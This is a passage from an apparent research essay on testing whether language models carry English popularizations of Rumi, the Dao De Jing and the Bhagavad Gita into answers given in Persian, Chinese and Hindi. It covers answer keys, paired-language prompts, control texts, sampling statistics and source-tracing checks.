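The Persian commentators broadly agree that the lament concerns the soul's distance from God, but they differ over who the reed is, so the answer key includes two readings. In a short treatise on the opening, the fifteenth-century poet Jami interprets the reed as a person who has become nothing but a wave on the eternal sea. Badi' al-Zaman Foruzanfar, the leading Iranian Rumi scholar of the twentieth century, interprets it as Rumi himself, emptied of self and moved by the beloved.

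Barks's claim that all language is a longing for home is a more useful marker than heartbreak or "longing for the source". It comes from the prose introducing his version, where he turns the reed's lament into a claim about speech. Commentators don't usually take the passage to be about speech in general, but a tester would still have to count how often they mention it, and how often popular Persian writers do. The other two markers are weaker because both ideas are also in the Persian. Barks's reed says that anyone apart from someone he loves will understand it, but a few couplets later the Persian reed is also the companion of whoever has been parted from a *yar*, a friend or beloved.

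This passage may therefore be a better test of a model's knowledge of the native readings than of leakage. The quatrain about the desert plain is a better test for leakage because Barks added more to it.

### *Wu wei* in chapter 43

In chapter 43 of the *Dao De Jing*, the softest thing in the world overcomes the hardest, and what has no substance enters where there is no gap. This is how the speaker knows the benefit of *wu wei*. A model is asked in Chinese what that benefit is.

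Wang Bi, the third-century philosopher whose commentary became the standard one, stays close to the text's images. He says that what is empty and soft gets through everywhere, and that the benefit of *wu wei* follows from this. On chapter 37, he explains *wu wei* as following what is so of itself. The commentary under the name Heshang Gong, "the old man by the river", is more practical and distinguishes two benefits of *wu wei*: in governing the body it helps one's vital spirit, and in governing the state it helps the people.

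These readings rule out several candidate markers. "Not forcing things" is close to Wang Bi's reading, health and calm are close to Heshang Gong's, and effortless skill has a precedent in the *Zhuangzi*'s cook. A warning that *wu wei* doesn't mean laziness is also unsuitable, because the phrase can describe a life without achievement in everyday Chinese, so Chinese teachers have their own reasons to give that warning.

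The remaining, narrower idea is that *wu wei* is a technique for performing better at sport or work, as with Mitchell's athlete. An answer that mentions *xinliu*, the modern Chinese term for the psychologists' "flow", would have this marker. The marker probably has a high ratio against the old commentaries, but Chinese self-help writers know about flow too, so its usefulness depends on the comparison with Chinese popular text.

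### *Gita* 2.47 in Sanskrit

In verse 2.47 of the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna tells Arjuna that he has a right only to action, never to its fruits. Arjuna should not make the fruits his motive or cling to inaction. *Commentary by Swami Mukundananda* calls the verse extremely popular, so a model will have seen it explained many times.

The three great commentators explain the verse quite differently. Shankara takes "for action alone" to mean "not for steadfastness in Knowledge". His commentary appears in English translation alongside Chinmayananda's in *Swami Chinmayananda Commentary*. He believes that liberation comes from knowledge, so he reads the verse partly as a limit on Arjuna, who isn't ready for that path. He adds that anyone who acts out of thirst for results becomes the cause of those results.

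In the English version of Ramanuja's commentary titled *2.47 karmaṇy evādhikāras te (Original)*, Krishna is addressing someone whose only aim is liberation. Desire for the fruit of works binds a person, but the same works lead to liberation if he performs them as worship. He should not even consider himself the agent, because agency belongs to the qualities of nature or to the Lord. Ramanuja also connects "inaction" with Arjuna's earlier refusal to fight, so he takes Krishna to be telling Arjuna to go to war.

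Madhvacharya argues in *Bhagavad Gita* that desire for the fruits of action is wrong even for the wise. He holds that human effort can't produce the fruits by itself, because the Lord ordains them independently.

For Chinmayananda, the verse contains the secret of "all real achievements". He says people fail because they waste mental energy on fear of failure, and that if they forget themselves in noble work, it "must always end in a brilliant success". He also says that the past is dead and the future not yet born, so people should live fully in the present. He keeps the traditional goal of realising the Self, for which selfless action prepares the mind by purifying it. But the promise of success and the advice to live in the present are good candidate markers, because neither appears in the three classical comments on this verse.

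Another candidate, "prescribed duty", fails as a marker because native commentary supports it. The Sanskrit just has "action", but Mukundananda translates it as "prescribed duties", and *Contents of the Gītā Summarized*, the second chapter of Swami Prabhupada's *Bhagavad-gītā As It Is*, has "prescribed duty". A tester who compared these versions with the verse alone would think that the English translators had added the idea. However, *2.47 karmaNi EvAdhikAras thE*, a word-by-word explanation in Ramanuja's tradition, takes the actions to be daily and periodic duties.

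Modern Sanskrit prose is so scarce that the tester can't calculate a ratio against popular Sanskrit writing and has to use popular Hindi text instead.

### The same verse in Hindi

Hindi readers often meet the verse in Swami Ramsukhdas's *Sadhaka Sanjivani*, a commentary from the religious publisher Gita Press that Gita Supersite also credits. Ramsukhdas explains that only human beings can perform new actions, while other creatures live out the results of old ones. He also says that people are free to do their duty but the results are in God's hands. This is close to Madhva's point, though Ramsukhdas wrote seven centuries later for ordinary Hindi readers.

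For Gandhi, everything else in the *Gita* is arranged around renouncing the fruit of action. He warns that a person who dwells on the result grows impatient and angry, then uses any means to get it. Renouncing the fruit doesn't allow carelessness, because one must still consider the likely result and the right means. Gandhi also writes that whoever renounces the fruit receives it a thousandfold.

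That last remark comes close to Chinmayananda's brilliant success. If many Hindi writers repeat it, success will be a poor marker in Hindi even if it is a good one in Sanskrit. Living in the present may be a better marker, but Chinmayananda's own book is available in Hindi, and motivational speakers presumably use the verse in much the same way. A tester might well find no usable Hindi marker for this verse, and the key should then record that a Hindi answer can't show whether the model carried over an English popularization.

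### What if the commentators disagree, or are wrong?

Someone might object that no native reading exists for a model to depart from. Dasgupta (1932) writes in *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2* that adherents of different schools wrote commentaries on the *Gita*, and that each explained it "in its own favour". They also had other scriptures to defend. *Vedānta commentators on the Bhagavadgītā 2.46* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2020) points out that all three commentators it discusses had to reconcile the poem's statements about the Vedas with the Vedas themselves.

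In *Gita Rahasya*, Tilak makes the charge against Shankara in particular. On an older reading of the *Gita*, a person who had gained spiritual knowledge still had to keep performing his duties. Tilak complains that Shankara found this unpalatable and wrote his commentary solely to refute it. Tilak was a leader of the Indian independence movement and had his own reasons to want the *Gita* read as a call to action.

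Modern scholars may also reject a reading that every old commentator accepted. In the version of the *Dao De Jing* that Wang Bi explained, chapter 37 begins with the Way's constant *wu wei*. In the silk manuscripts found at Mawangdui in 1973, the Way is constantly nameless instead, although the older bamboo slips from Guodian do have *wu wei*. A model's answer could therefore differ from Wang Bi's reading because it reflects current scholarship rather than Mitchell.

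The tester can handle most of this by listing every attested reading and checking whether an answer falls outside all of them. The tester doesn't have to decide whether Shankara or Ramanuja was right, and a reading can be native even if it is bad philology. An answer that matches any listed reading doesn't count as leakage, even if it also has a marker. An answer that matches none of them and has a marker is a likely case of leakage. If it matches none and has no marker, the model has probably made a mistake or given a vague answer, and the tester should count these answers separately.

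This rule makes the test conservative. Gandhi and Abhinavagupta both support an inner reading of the *Gita*'s battle, so the test would miss a model that took this framing entirely from Easwaran. Gandhi's preface also shows how the list could keep growing. He concedes that the poem, read literally, may allow someone who has renounced all fruits of action to fight a physical war, but forty years of trying to live by it have convinced him that complete renunciation is impossible without non-violence. He expects the meaning of the poem's great words to keep changing from age to age. On that view, almost any sincere reading could become native, so the tester has to limit which readings count. She might require a named commentator, or two unconnected ones, but she has to decide before she sees any model's answers.

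### Two digital resources for the *Gita*

*Darshana Graph* (Bose, 2026) released a collection that covers part of this work. Its 125,040 records of Indian philosophical texts place the original Sanskrit or Pali beside an English translation. About 8,500 of them, mostly Hindu, link commentaries to the verses they explain. These commentaries are by eighteen commentators from five schools of Vedanta and other traditions. A tester can look up a verse and compare the schools' commentaries on it without searching through separate books.

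The remaining records are less useful here because 91.6 percent of the collection is the Buddhist Pali Canon. Bose also warns that the translators' choices affect the English text and that he did not try to separate their influence from the commentators'. Since the key is supposed to keep English framings out, the tester should check every reading against the Sanskrit. Some labels also need changing. Bose lists Prabhupada as a commentator of his school, next to Shankara, but Prabhupada wrote for English readers and belongs with English popular text in this key.

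Bose used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract 28,322 relationships between concepts from the texts, such as whether the self is identical with ultimate reality. The model gave about 70 percent of them a general label instead of a particular school's, even where the prompt made the school obvious. Bose checked the results informally but did not measure their accuracy on a random sample. The extracted relationships may suggest where the schools disagree, but the answer key should be based on the commentaries.

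Bose also tried, unsuccessfully, to use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about) to measure how far the schools differ on each concept. The schools famously disagree about ultimate reality, but this method ranked it as the concept on which they differed least. Commentators can use the same vocabulary to make opposite claims. A model's answer that contradicts Shankara could therefore get a high similarity score if a tester compared it with his commentary this way.

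*A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya* (Maharaj, 2026) lets a tester search the Sanskrit of Shankara's own commentaries on the *Gita*, the *Brahma Sutras* and ten Upanishads. Sanskrit words fuse at their edges and form long compounds, so an ordinary search misses most occurrences of a term. In the digital reader, a search for a word's dictionary form also finds it inside compounds, and clicking on any word shows its parts, grammar and an English meaning. A tester who wants to know whether Shankara ever connects action with worldly success can find the relevant words in minutes, but still has to read the passages.

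The reader covers only one commentator, and a language model, Claude Opus, helped produce the analyses. Maharaj rates 82.6 percent of the commentary's 95,587 distinct word forms as high-confidence. Where an independent lexicon lists one of these high-confidence forms, the grammatical analysis matches it in 99.4 percent of cases, but the lexicon covers only about 27 percent of the simple nouns and adjectives he could have checked. Language models also rated the English meanings, and expert review continues. Using those meanings unchecked in an answer key for testing the same family of models would be unwise.

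### Why each item needs two forms

Even with a perfect answer key, an open question alone can't show whether a model lacks the native reading or just didn't offer it. A multiple-choice version of the same item helps to separate the two. Chelombitko and colleagues found that models chose gods' names from a list far more often than they produced them, and work on Persian poetry has found the same gap.

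In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs Through Persian Allusions*, Nobakhtian, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested eleven models on allusions, which are indirect references to stories, scripture and people. They took 200 couplets from Ganjoor, a free online library of Persian poetry, and two experts identified the allusions. In one, Hafez asks God to cool the fire in his soul as God did for Khalil, an allusion to Abraham surviving the fire.

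The researchers first asked the models to explain 127 of the allusions directly, and an expert accepted only complete and accurate explanations. The models then had to find the allusion in each couplet, once by choosing among five options or "none" and once without options. The eleven models averaged 88 percent accuracy with options and 57 percent without. The table gives the percentages for six of the models.

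| Model | Direct explanation | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 93.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.6 | 92.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.7 | 91.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7 | 90.5 | 47.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.9 | 74.0 | 39.0 |

In multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek R1 identified the allusion to the story in which women cut their hands instead of their fruit when they see the beautiful Yusuf. It missed the allusion in an open question about a poem that mentioned the hands and the fruit without naming Yusuf.

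Nobakhtian and colleagues conclude that the models contain knowledge that they fail to retrieve. This fits Llama's results well, but QwQ did much better on multiple choice than its knowledge would explain. The researchers found that models with little knowledge could match words in the options to words in the poem, so the multiple-choice score overstates knowledge. In a leakage test, the popular and native options should match in length, plainness and closeness to the wording of the passage. A direct question such as "How did Jami explain the reed?" is a useful third check.

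The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 75 new texts with the same kinds of allusion, to test whether models had merely memorised discussions of famous poems. DeepSeek V3 fell from 64 to 46.6 percent on open questions, while R1, which writes out its reasoning, barely changed. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may drop less. The drop is still a reason to include questions in which a user describes her own situation, since a model can't answer those by repeating a standard explanation. An answer key also helped with grading, because GPT-4o agreed poorly with human graders until the researchers gave it the correct allusions.

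Niazi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) collected 4,514 multiple-choice questions on Persian literature for *PersLitEval* from preparation materials for the Konkur, Iran's university entrance exam. They tested six models with ten kinds of prompt. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged only 45 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but some questions test spelling, grammar and word formation. It did better on the 1,107 questions about a passage's main message, scoring 58 percent with a plain prompt and 67 percent when given worked examples with explanations.

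These questions are useful templates for a tester because Iranian teachers wrote them, including the wrong options, in Persian. But nobody designed the wrong options to represent English popular readings, so a wrong answer doesn't indicate leakage from English. Most of Gemini's errors on questions about a verse's main message were misreadings of the verse, such as confusing a cause with a result. The researchers didn't use open questions or test people, so the scores can't show what a model would write without answer options or how an Iranian student would do.

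One of the prompts told the model to translate the question into English internally before answering. This lowered Gemini's main-message score from 58.5 to 56.6 percent, and across the six models it did worst of all the prompts on questions about meaning. Telling Gemini to reason step by step, with no mention of English, lowered its score by almost the same amount. The researchers take the translation prompt's results as confirmation that Persian poetic meaning is lost when it passes through English, but the extra instruction itself may have lowered the scores, and nobody checked whether the model really translated anything.

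For the leakage test, the tester should ask the open and multiple-choice questions in separate conversations, so that the options don't influence the open answers. If the model's open answer explains the reed's lament as language longing for home, but it chooses the soul's distance from God from the list, it can probably recognize the native reading but defaults to the popular one. If it chooses the popular reading from the list as well, it may never have learned the commentators' reading.

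## What can the same question asked in two languages show?

If a model's English and Persian answers about the quatrain of the desert plain both say that God lies beyond faith and unbelief, the match isn't evidence of leakage, because that is roughly what the quatrain says. If both answers instead say that people should meet without judging each other, leakage is more likely, but the Persian answer could still come from Iranian popular writers who reached that view on their own.

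Different answers in the two languages don't rule out English influence on the Persian ones either. The English answer may quote Barks's line about a field while the Persian one describes the knower's prostration, but the next three Persian answers may all turn the plain into a meeting place. A developer might also have trained its model, in English, to point out that Barks's version isn't a translation. The popular framing could then appear less often in English answers than in Persian ones, even though it came from English text.

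Paired prompts (the same question in two or more languages, with everything else held fixed) therefore need to be supplemented with other comparisons. The design here is a proposal, but researchers have used its parts on other subjects.

### Building the comparison

The tester uses the same model version, settings and instructions before the question, and starts a new conversation for every answer. The wording is harder to keep the same, so a native Persian speaker writes the question, one translator translates it into English, and a second translates the English back into Persian without seeing the original. The three then resolve any differences in meaning.

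One answer per language is not enough, because models choose each token partly at random. The tester might collect ten answers to each question and write several paraphrases of it in each language. If rewording the Persian question changes how often the popular framing appears as much as switching to English does, the language may have little to do with the difference. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) applies this comparison to models' written reasoning. In all 21 pairs of languages, the steps that led to the same correct answer could depend more on the language of the question than on its wording within one language. Similarly, Chelombitko and colleagues found that successes and failures correlated better within a language than between two.

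If a model uses the popular framing less in Persian than in English, Persian commentary may have displaced it, or the model may use it less in any language other than English. Asking the same questions in a third language, one with no strong connection to either the English popularizations or the work's own tradition, helps to distinguish these explanations. For Rumi, Finnish might work, but Turkish, Urdu and Arabic would not, because each has its own literature about him. If the framing is clearly rarer in Persian than in Finnish, Persian commentary probably made a difference. If it is equally rare in both, there is no sign that the commentary did. Publishers translate popular spiritual books into many languages, so the tester should check which ones are sold in Finnish.

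The last addition is a control work that few people know in English. For the *Masnavi*, this could be the *Hadiqat al-haqiqa* of Sana'i, a twelfth-century Sufi poet whom Rumi admired. One of its couplets says that unbelief and religion both run along God's path, declaring that He is one and has no partner. A model could easily turn that into advice about not judging other people, so the popular framing has a fair chance to appear. For the *Dao De Jing*, the tester might use the *Huainanzi*, a Daoist-influenced collection from the second century BC. For the *Gita*, the tester could use the *Anugita*, a later part of the same epic in which Arjuna has forgotten the teaching and Krishna instructs him again.

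### A worked example

Suppose the tester writes 20 questions about Rumi's work and 20 about Sana'i's, and collects ten answers to each in both languages. The table shows the share of answers that turn a passage about God into advice about accepting other people. All the numbers are invented.

| Language of the question | Rumi | Sana'i (control) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
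| English | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

The 30-point gap within Persian is the estimate of leakage. The Sana'i rate of 10 percent stands in for *p*₀, the unobservable rate at which the framing would appear if the training data contained no English popular text. Subtracting it also removes the effect of habits that apply equally to both poets, such as a tendency to turn any religious verse into comforting advice.

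The 55-point gap in English shows that the model has learned to associate this framing with Rumi in particular. Without that gap, it would be hard to attribute the 30-point gap in Persian to English. Dividing 30 by 55 gives a rough estimate that the association is a little over half as strong in Persian as in English. The 25-point difference between the gaps is a poor measure of carryover because it shrinks as carryover grows. It would be zero if the framing carried over completely and 55 if it didn't carry over at all.

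Several things besides leakage could produce the 30 points. Rumi's verses may fit this reading better than Sana'i's do. Rumi is far more widely read in Iran, so Iranian spiritual writers have had more opportunity to develop their own popular reading of him. Some of the Persian pages about him may be translations from English.

A second control would be Sa'di, the thirteenth-century author of the *Golestan*, who is also famous in Iran but has had far less popular success than Rumi in America, though he is more of a moralist than a mystic. If Persian answers about Sa'di rarely have the framing either, Rumi's fame in Iran becomes a less likely explanation. Passages of the *Masnavi* that the popularizers ignored can serve as a third control, although a model might apply the American reading to everything Rumi wrote.

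The 30 points also come with sampling error. If every answer were independent, the standard error of a gap between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* answers each, would be

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

With 200 answers per poet, the standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from 22 to 38 points. This interval is too narrow, because ten answers to one question resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *r* is their correlation. If *r* is 0.3, another invented figure, the 200 answers are equivalent to only about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 15 and 45 points, which still excludes zero leakage.

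To estimate the gap to within 10 points either way, the tester would need the equivalent of about 127 independent answers per poet. That means roughly 47 questions with ten answers each, or 83 questions with two answers each. The second plan needs about 170 answers instead of 470, but many more questions have to be written. Repeating the same 20 questions wouldn't be enough, because no number of answers to them would be equivalent to more than about 67 independent ones. Comparing the two gaps is harder still. At the sample size in the table, the 25-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

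### An audit in English, Mandarin and Portuguese

The published study closest to this design is *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), in which Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked models about seven disputes between China and the United States, including Taiwan, tariffs and Xinjiang. They tested five models from Chinese companies, five from American companies and one from Mistral in France.

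A model that agrees with whatever it reads can look as if it holds an opinion, so the researchers posed each proposition in two opposite forms. For example, one form is that a formal US promise to defend Taiwan would stabilise the region more than destabilise it, and the other is the reverse. Models chose one of four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researchers scored each choice from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). Strongly agreeing with the first form scores +2 and strongly agreeing with the reverse scores −2, so a model that does both averages zero. A model with a real position agrees with one form and disagrees with the other, so both scores have the same sign.

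Guey and colleagues call the average of the two scores "net bias" and half the difference between them "swing". Mistral's model and Alibaba's Qwen both had a swing of 0.22, so they were equally prone to agree with a proposition whichever form it took. But Qwen had a net bias of −0.73, while Mistral's was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Mistral's model agreed more readily than any other in the study, so an audit that used only one form of each proposition could have mistaken this agreement for bias.

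The researchers gave each of the 11 models all seven propositions in both forms, in English and Mandarin, 64 times each, for a total of 19,712 responses. They put a randomly chosen phrase before and after each proposition so that no single wording of the request could drive the results. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin. The mean shift was 0.84 points (95 percent interval 0.61 to 1.06), and the shifts for individual models ranged from 0.49 to 1.32. In Portuguese, a language of neither country, the mean shift was only 0.12 and appeared in 8 of the 11 models, so most of the Mandarin effect is specific to Mandarin.

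Contrary to the average pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 gave more pro-American answers on Taiwan in Mandarin than in English. With only seven propositions, one such topic can shift the average considerably, so anyone testing classical texts should report results for each passage as well as the overall average.

This is good evidence that the language of a question can matter a lot, and it is hard to reconcile with Haslett and colleagues' surveys, where changing the language barely altered models' moral ratings. The subject may explain the difference. Citing work by Waight and colleagues on state media, Guey and colleagues attribute the Mandarin shift to training text, but they only observed answers and didn't manipulate the training. Chinese state media repeat one position on Taiwan in much the same words, whereas the commentators on the *Dao De Jing* disagree with one another. Chinese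 writing about *wu wei* may therefore influence answers less than Chinese writing about Taiwan does.

Testers can use the reversed form for interpretive questions if they offer a choice between readings. A model could rate the claim that the quatrain is more about the knower's surrender to God than about people meeting without judgment, and then rate the same claim with the two readings swapped. Testers can also use the Portuguese comparison and Guey and colleagues' method of counting evidence. Guey and colleagues base their statistics on the 11 models or the 308 combinations of model, topic, language and form, and do not treat the 19,712 responses as separate evidence.

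The study's single scale from one side to the other does not suit this test. Jami and Foruzanfar disagree about who the reed is, but both readings come from the Persian tradition, so a model that accepts both hasn't contradicted itself or shown a tendency to agree with whatever it is given. The researchers also concede that they measured positions on controlled propositions, not free discussion, so a leakage test needs open questions as well as forced-choice ones.

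### Is the difference just random variation?

English and Persian answers can also differ because the model is less certain in one language. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that this explains most of the accuracy models lose when a question is in a different language from the source that documents the fact. For example, when asked in Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gave 1992 as the year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact taken from a Hindi source. Its answers in other languages were often wrong but scattered around the right year.

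The researchers model this with a score for every possible answer. Applied to readings of a poem, the probability of reading *k* would be

P(*k*) = exp(*αz*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*αz*ⱼ)

where *z*ₖ is how strongly the model favours that reading and *α* is how decisive it is. If a change of language only lowers *α*, the readings keep their order but their probabilities move closer together. Piratla and colleagues call the resulting errors unbiased. If the change of language puts a different reading on top, the errors are biased.

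Suppose, with invented scores, that the commentators' reading scores 2, Barks's scores 1 and a vague answer scores 0. When *α* is 1, the model gives the commentators' reading 67 percent of the time and Barks's 24 percent. When *α* is 0.5, it gives them 51 percent and 31 percent of the time. Barks's popular reading becomes more common even though the model ranks the readings in the same order.

Collecting more answers helps to distinguish unbiased errors from biased ones. With enough answers, the most common answer should be the same in each language if the errors are unbiased, while biased errors would only make the disagreement clearer. Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of five models, and the languages agreed more as they pooled more answers. They estimate that the errors were unbiased for about 90 percent of the examples in a set of factual questions and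 95 percent in a multiple-choice set.

The 90 percent figure may be too high. For the factual questions, the researchers averaged the answers from eleven languages before comparing them with the source language, so a bias in one language could cancel an opposite bias in another. These questions also have one correct answer each. When a model is unsure of a date, its guesses will scatter around the correct one, but it may give the most famous reading of a quatrain every time it is unsure what the quatrain means.

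In the worked example, Barks's popular framing falls from 70 percent of answers in English to 40 percent in Persian. If the other 60 percent of Persian answers are spread across vague and mistaken readings, his framing is still the most common, and the model may just be less certain in Persian. If 50 percent of the Persian answers follow the commentators, their reading is now the most common, and uncertainty alone can't explain the fall. Neither case explains the 30-point gap between Rumi and Sana'i in Persian well. The model probably knows less about Sana'i than about Rumi, so its answers about Sana'i should vary more and, if anything, include the popular framing more often.

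A tester should keep the model's default randomness, which is what most users get. Turning it off doesn't avoid the problem, because the model can then give the same wrong answer ten times and look certain. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most probable next token. Gemini dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time at zero, but at the default setting its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years.

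### Is the model just worse at Persian?

A model that understands Persian less well than English may miss what a commentator says, or be unable to give more than a thin answer. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) isolated the loss in understanding by varying only the language of the passage. It tested five recent models on 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. The questions and answers stayed in English, so weak writing in the other language couldn't lower the score.

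On the questions that required inference or synthesis, the models averaged 0.456 in English, on a scale where 1 means that an answer has the same words as the reference answer. Their scores fell by an average of 0.078 when the passage was in one of the 16 languages, and by 0.061 when it was in Portuguese. Most of the drop therefore comes with any move away from English, and the average drop across the 16 languages is only about 0.016 larger than the drop in Portuguese. The result was stable over three repeated runs. The researchers calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole articles, which accounts for the similarity between answers to related questions, as the worked example requires.

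Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which rewards answers that share words with the reference answers. The articles are Jehovah's Witness publications, written in English and translated by people, and a language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the English versions. A model that reads the English passage can reuse its exact words, while one that reads the Portuguese has to choose its own English words and may lose points for a correct paraphrase. The largest losses were on questions about literal details, which fits this explanation. Human raters, who didn't score by shared words, also preferred answers from languages with more digital resources, but only in 61.6 percent of 138 clear choices.

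The study leaves out Persian, Chinese and Hindi, but its method is easy to borrow. A tester could give the model Foruzanfar's explanation of the reed in Persian, then a careful English translation, and ask the same questions about both. If the model answers equally well in both cases, poor comprehension is unlikely to be why its own answers don't draw on the commentators.

*Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) does include Hindi. It tests models on local Indian customs that depart from the dominant ones, using 12 scenarios. In one, a man in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his caste from his own village, although local custom requires a bride from another village. All five models approved of the marriage. Native speakers translated each scenario into the language of its region, which was Hindi for four of the 12. The table gives the percentage of correct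 answers.

| Model | English | English, paraphrased | Regional language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.6 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Chhikara and colleagues conclude that regional languages make the models perform worse, and attribute this to a shortage of training text in those languages. Their test with reworded English scenarios weakens that conclusion. Gemini's score fell the most, from 83.3 to 50 percent, but it fell exactly as far when the English scenarios were reworded. GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral each fell by 8.3 points, which is one scenario. The researchers ran every prompt five times and got identical results, but they had set the temperature to zero, so the repetitions couldn't show how unstable the answers were. All five models are now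 old.

The wrong answers are more useful here than the scores. Several followed a better-known Indian custom, not a Western one. When asked about a wedding payment from the groom's family, for example, models talked about dowry, which comes from the bride's family. A Hindi answer about the *Gita* could similarly give Shankara's reading instead of Madhva's. A tester who checked only whether the answer matched Madhva's reading would then mistake the influence of another Indian school for foreign influence.

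A model that is weak in Persian should give vague answers, make mistakes and offer readings from the wrong school, rather than repeat Barks's additions. Its weakness should also affect answers about Sana'i at least as much as answers about Rumi. Weak Persian can therefore explain much of the fall from English to Persian in the worked example, but not much of the gap between the two poets within Persian.

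### Changing the name, the verse and the language of reasoning

If the gap within Persian remains after these checks, the tester can try to make it larger or smaller by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

The poet's name is the simplest part to change. Persian speakers call him Mowlana or Molavi, but they also know the name Rumi, which American books use. When Piratla and colleagues translated questions but kept the names in their original form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy they had lost. If the popular framing appears in 40 percent of Persian answers when the question uses Mowlana and 55 percent when it uses Rumi (both figures invented), the English name probably prompted the English reading. But Persian writers who call him Rumi may be translating from English, so the comparison can't show whether the model learned the framing from an English page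 or a Persian one. This test is of little use in Chinese, because scholarly and popular writing both use the name Laozi.

The tester can also vary whether the question quotes the original verse or only mentions its topic. Quoting the quatrain in Persian should make the model more likely to draw on commentaries and editions that print it, whereas a question about what Mowlana thought of religious differences could draw on almost anything. If the popular framing is common when the question gives only the topic and rare when it quotes the verse, the model has learned the native reading but usually needs the poem in the prompt to produce it. The English version of the question should also quote the verse in Persian, because an English translation would already contain somebody's interpretation. The word "wrongdoing" in the prompt, for example, would make Barks's reading much more likely.

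The tester should also control the language of written reasoning, since a model may reason in English between a Persian question and a Persian answer. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) examines five open models on mathematics and general knowledge. The models reasoned mostly in English in every setting, but tended to give the final answer in the language of the question. A tester who compares Persian with English questions without controlling the reasoning language may therefore be comparing answers that were both reached by reasoning in English.

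The remedy is to ask the model to reason in Persian in half of the conversations and in English in the other half, then check that it complied. This check is possible with open models, but companies often show users only a summary of the reasoning or hide it altogether. The language of reasoning may make a difference. *x1* (2026), which presents a family of models that choose a language to reason in for each question, found that the choice affected results on both cultural and mathematical questions. But making a model reason in Persian may also make it reason less well. If the popular framing disappears and the answers turn vague, the tester has probably found a loss of competence, so she should count answers that follow the commentators as well as those that follow Barks.

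If the assistant can search the web, the tester runs every question twice, once with search on and once with it off. A framing that appears only with search on probably came from a page the assistant had just found.

Trying both settings of all four changes gives 16 versions of each Persian question, but the tester doesn't need a full sample for every version. With 50 questions about Rumi and one answer to each version, there are 800 answers, including 400 for each name, 400 with the verse quoted, 400 with reasoning in Persian and 400 with search allowed. Every answer counts towards all four comparisons, and the same questions appear on both sides of each. Testing combinations of changes takes more answers. For example, to test whether the name "Rumi" matters more when the verse is missing, the reasoning is in English and search is on, the tester would have only 50 answers for each name in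 that combination.

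## How can a framing be traced to an English source?

Paired prompts can show that a popular framing appears more often in Persian answers about Rumi than in those about Sana'i, but they can't show where the model learned it. That requires an attribution check, which is any test of where a quotation or framing came from. A tester can run five such checks, listed here from weakest to strongest: ask the model for its source, look up the original, search the training text, test whether the model has memorized popular English phrases, and change the training data to see whether the answers change. Only the last comes close to testing the counterfactual in the definition of leakage.

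The best worked example of such a chain of checks is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which used six studies to examine whether Chinese state media affects what models write about China. Most of its steps can be adapted to Rumi, with one change. The paper looked for the influence of Chinese text on answers in the same language, whereas a test for leakage has to look for the influence of English text on Persian answers.

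### Asking the model

If a model writes in Persian that Mowlana invites us beyond right and wrong, the tester can ask which book this comes from. But the model normally has no record of the pages that shaped its answer, so it generates the reply as it would any other text. It may name Barks because critics such as Gamard discuss him in connection with the quatrain, or Foruzanfar because Persian writers on Rumi cite him so often. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues taught models to cite documents from their training data, but that requires changing the training itself.

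An English source that the model names is therefore only a lead, and the framing may still come from English even when the model names a Persian commentator. The tester should still ask for the original verse, since she can look that up.

### Looking up the original

This check is useful because some quotations exist only in English. Ladinsky's poems contain many that are credited to Hafez. A line often credited to Rumi, about seeking the barriers you have built against love instead of seeking love, comes from *A Course in Miracles*, an American spiritual book published in 1976. English websites credit Laozi with a saying that depressed people live in the past and anxious people live in the future. They also credit the *Gita* with a remark by the American aphorist Robert Brault about a clear path to a lesser goal.

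If a Persian answer attributes the line about barriers to Rumi, the source is English or a translation from English, because the line has no known Persian original. This is the strongest conclusion a single answer can support, but it doesn't show whether the model got the line from English text or from a translation.

To look up a Persian line, the tester should first standardise its spelling, because Persian text on the web mixes Arabic and Persian forms of the same letters. She then searches Ganjoor for two or three of the line's less common words, first within the poet's works and then across all poets. If the model translated the line from English, a Persian original may exist but use different words. A search for "right and wrong" in Persian won't find the quatrain about unbelief and Islam, so she also has to search for the line's images, such as the plain.

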